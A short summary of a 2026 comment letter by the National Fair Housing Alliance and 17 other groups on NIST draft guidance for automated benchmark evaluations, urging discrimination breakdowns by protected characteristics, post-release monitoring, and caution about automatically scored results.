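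The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft offers too little guidance on discrimination. They ask for results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics when AI is used in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare, and for monitoring after release. In their own test of AI housing recommendations, people who checked the raw results by hand found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting published rates.
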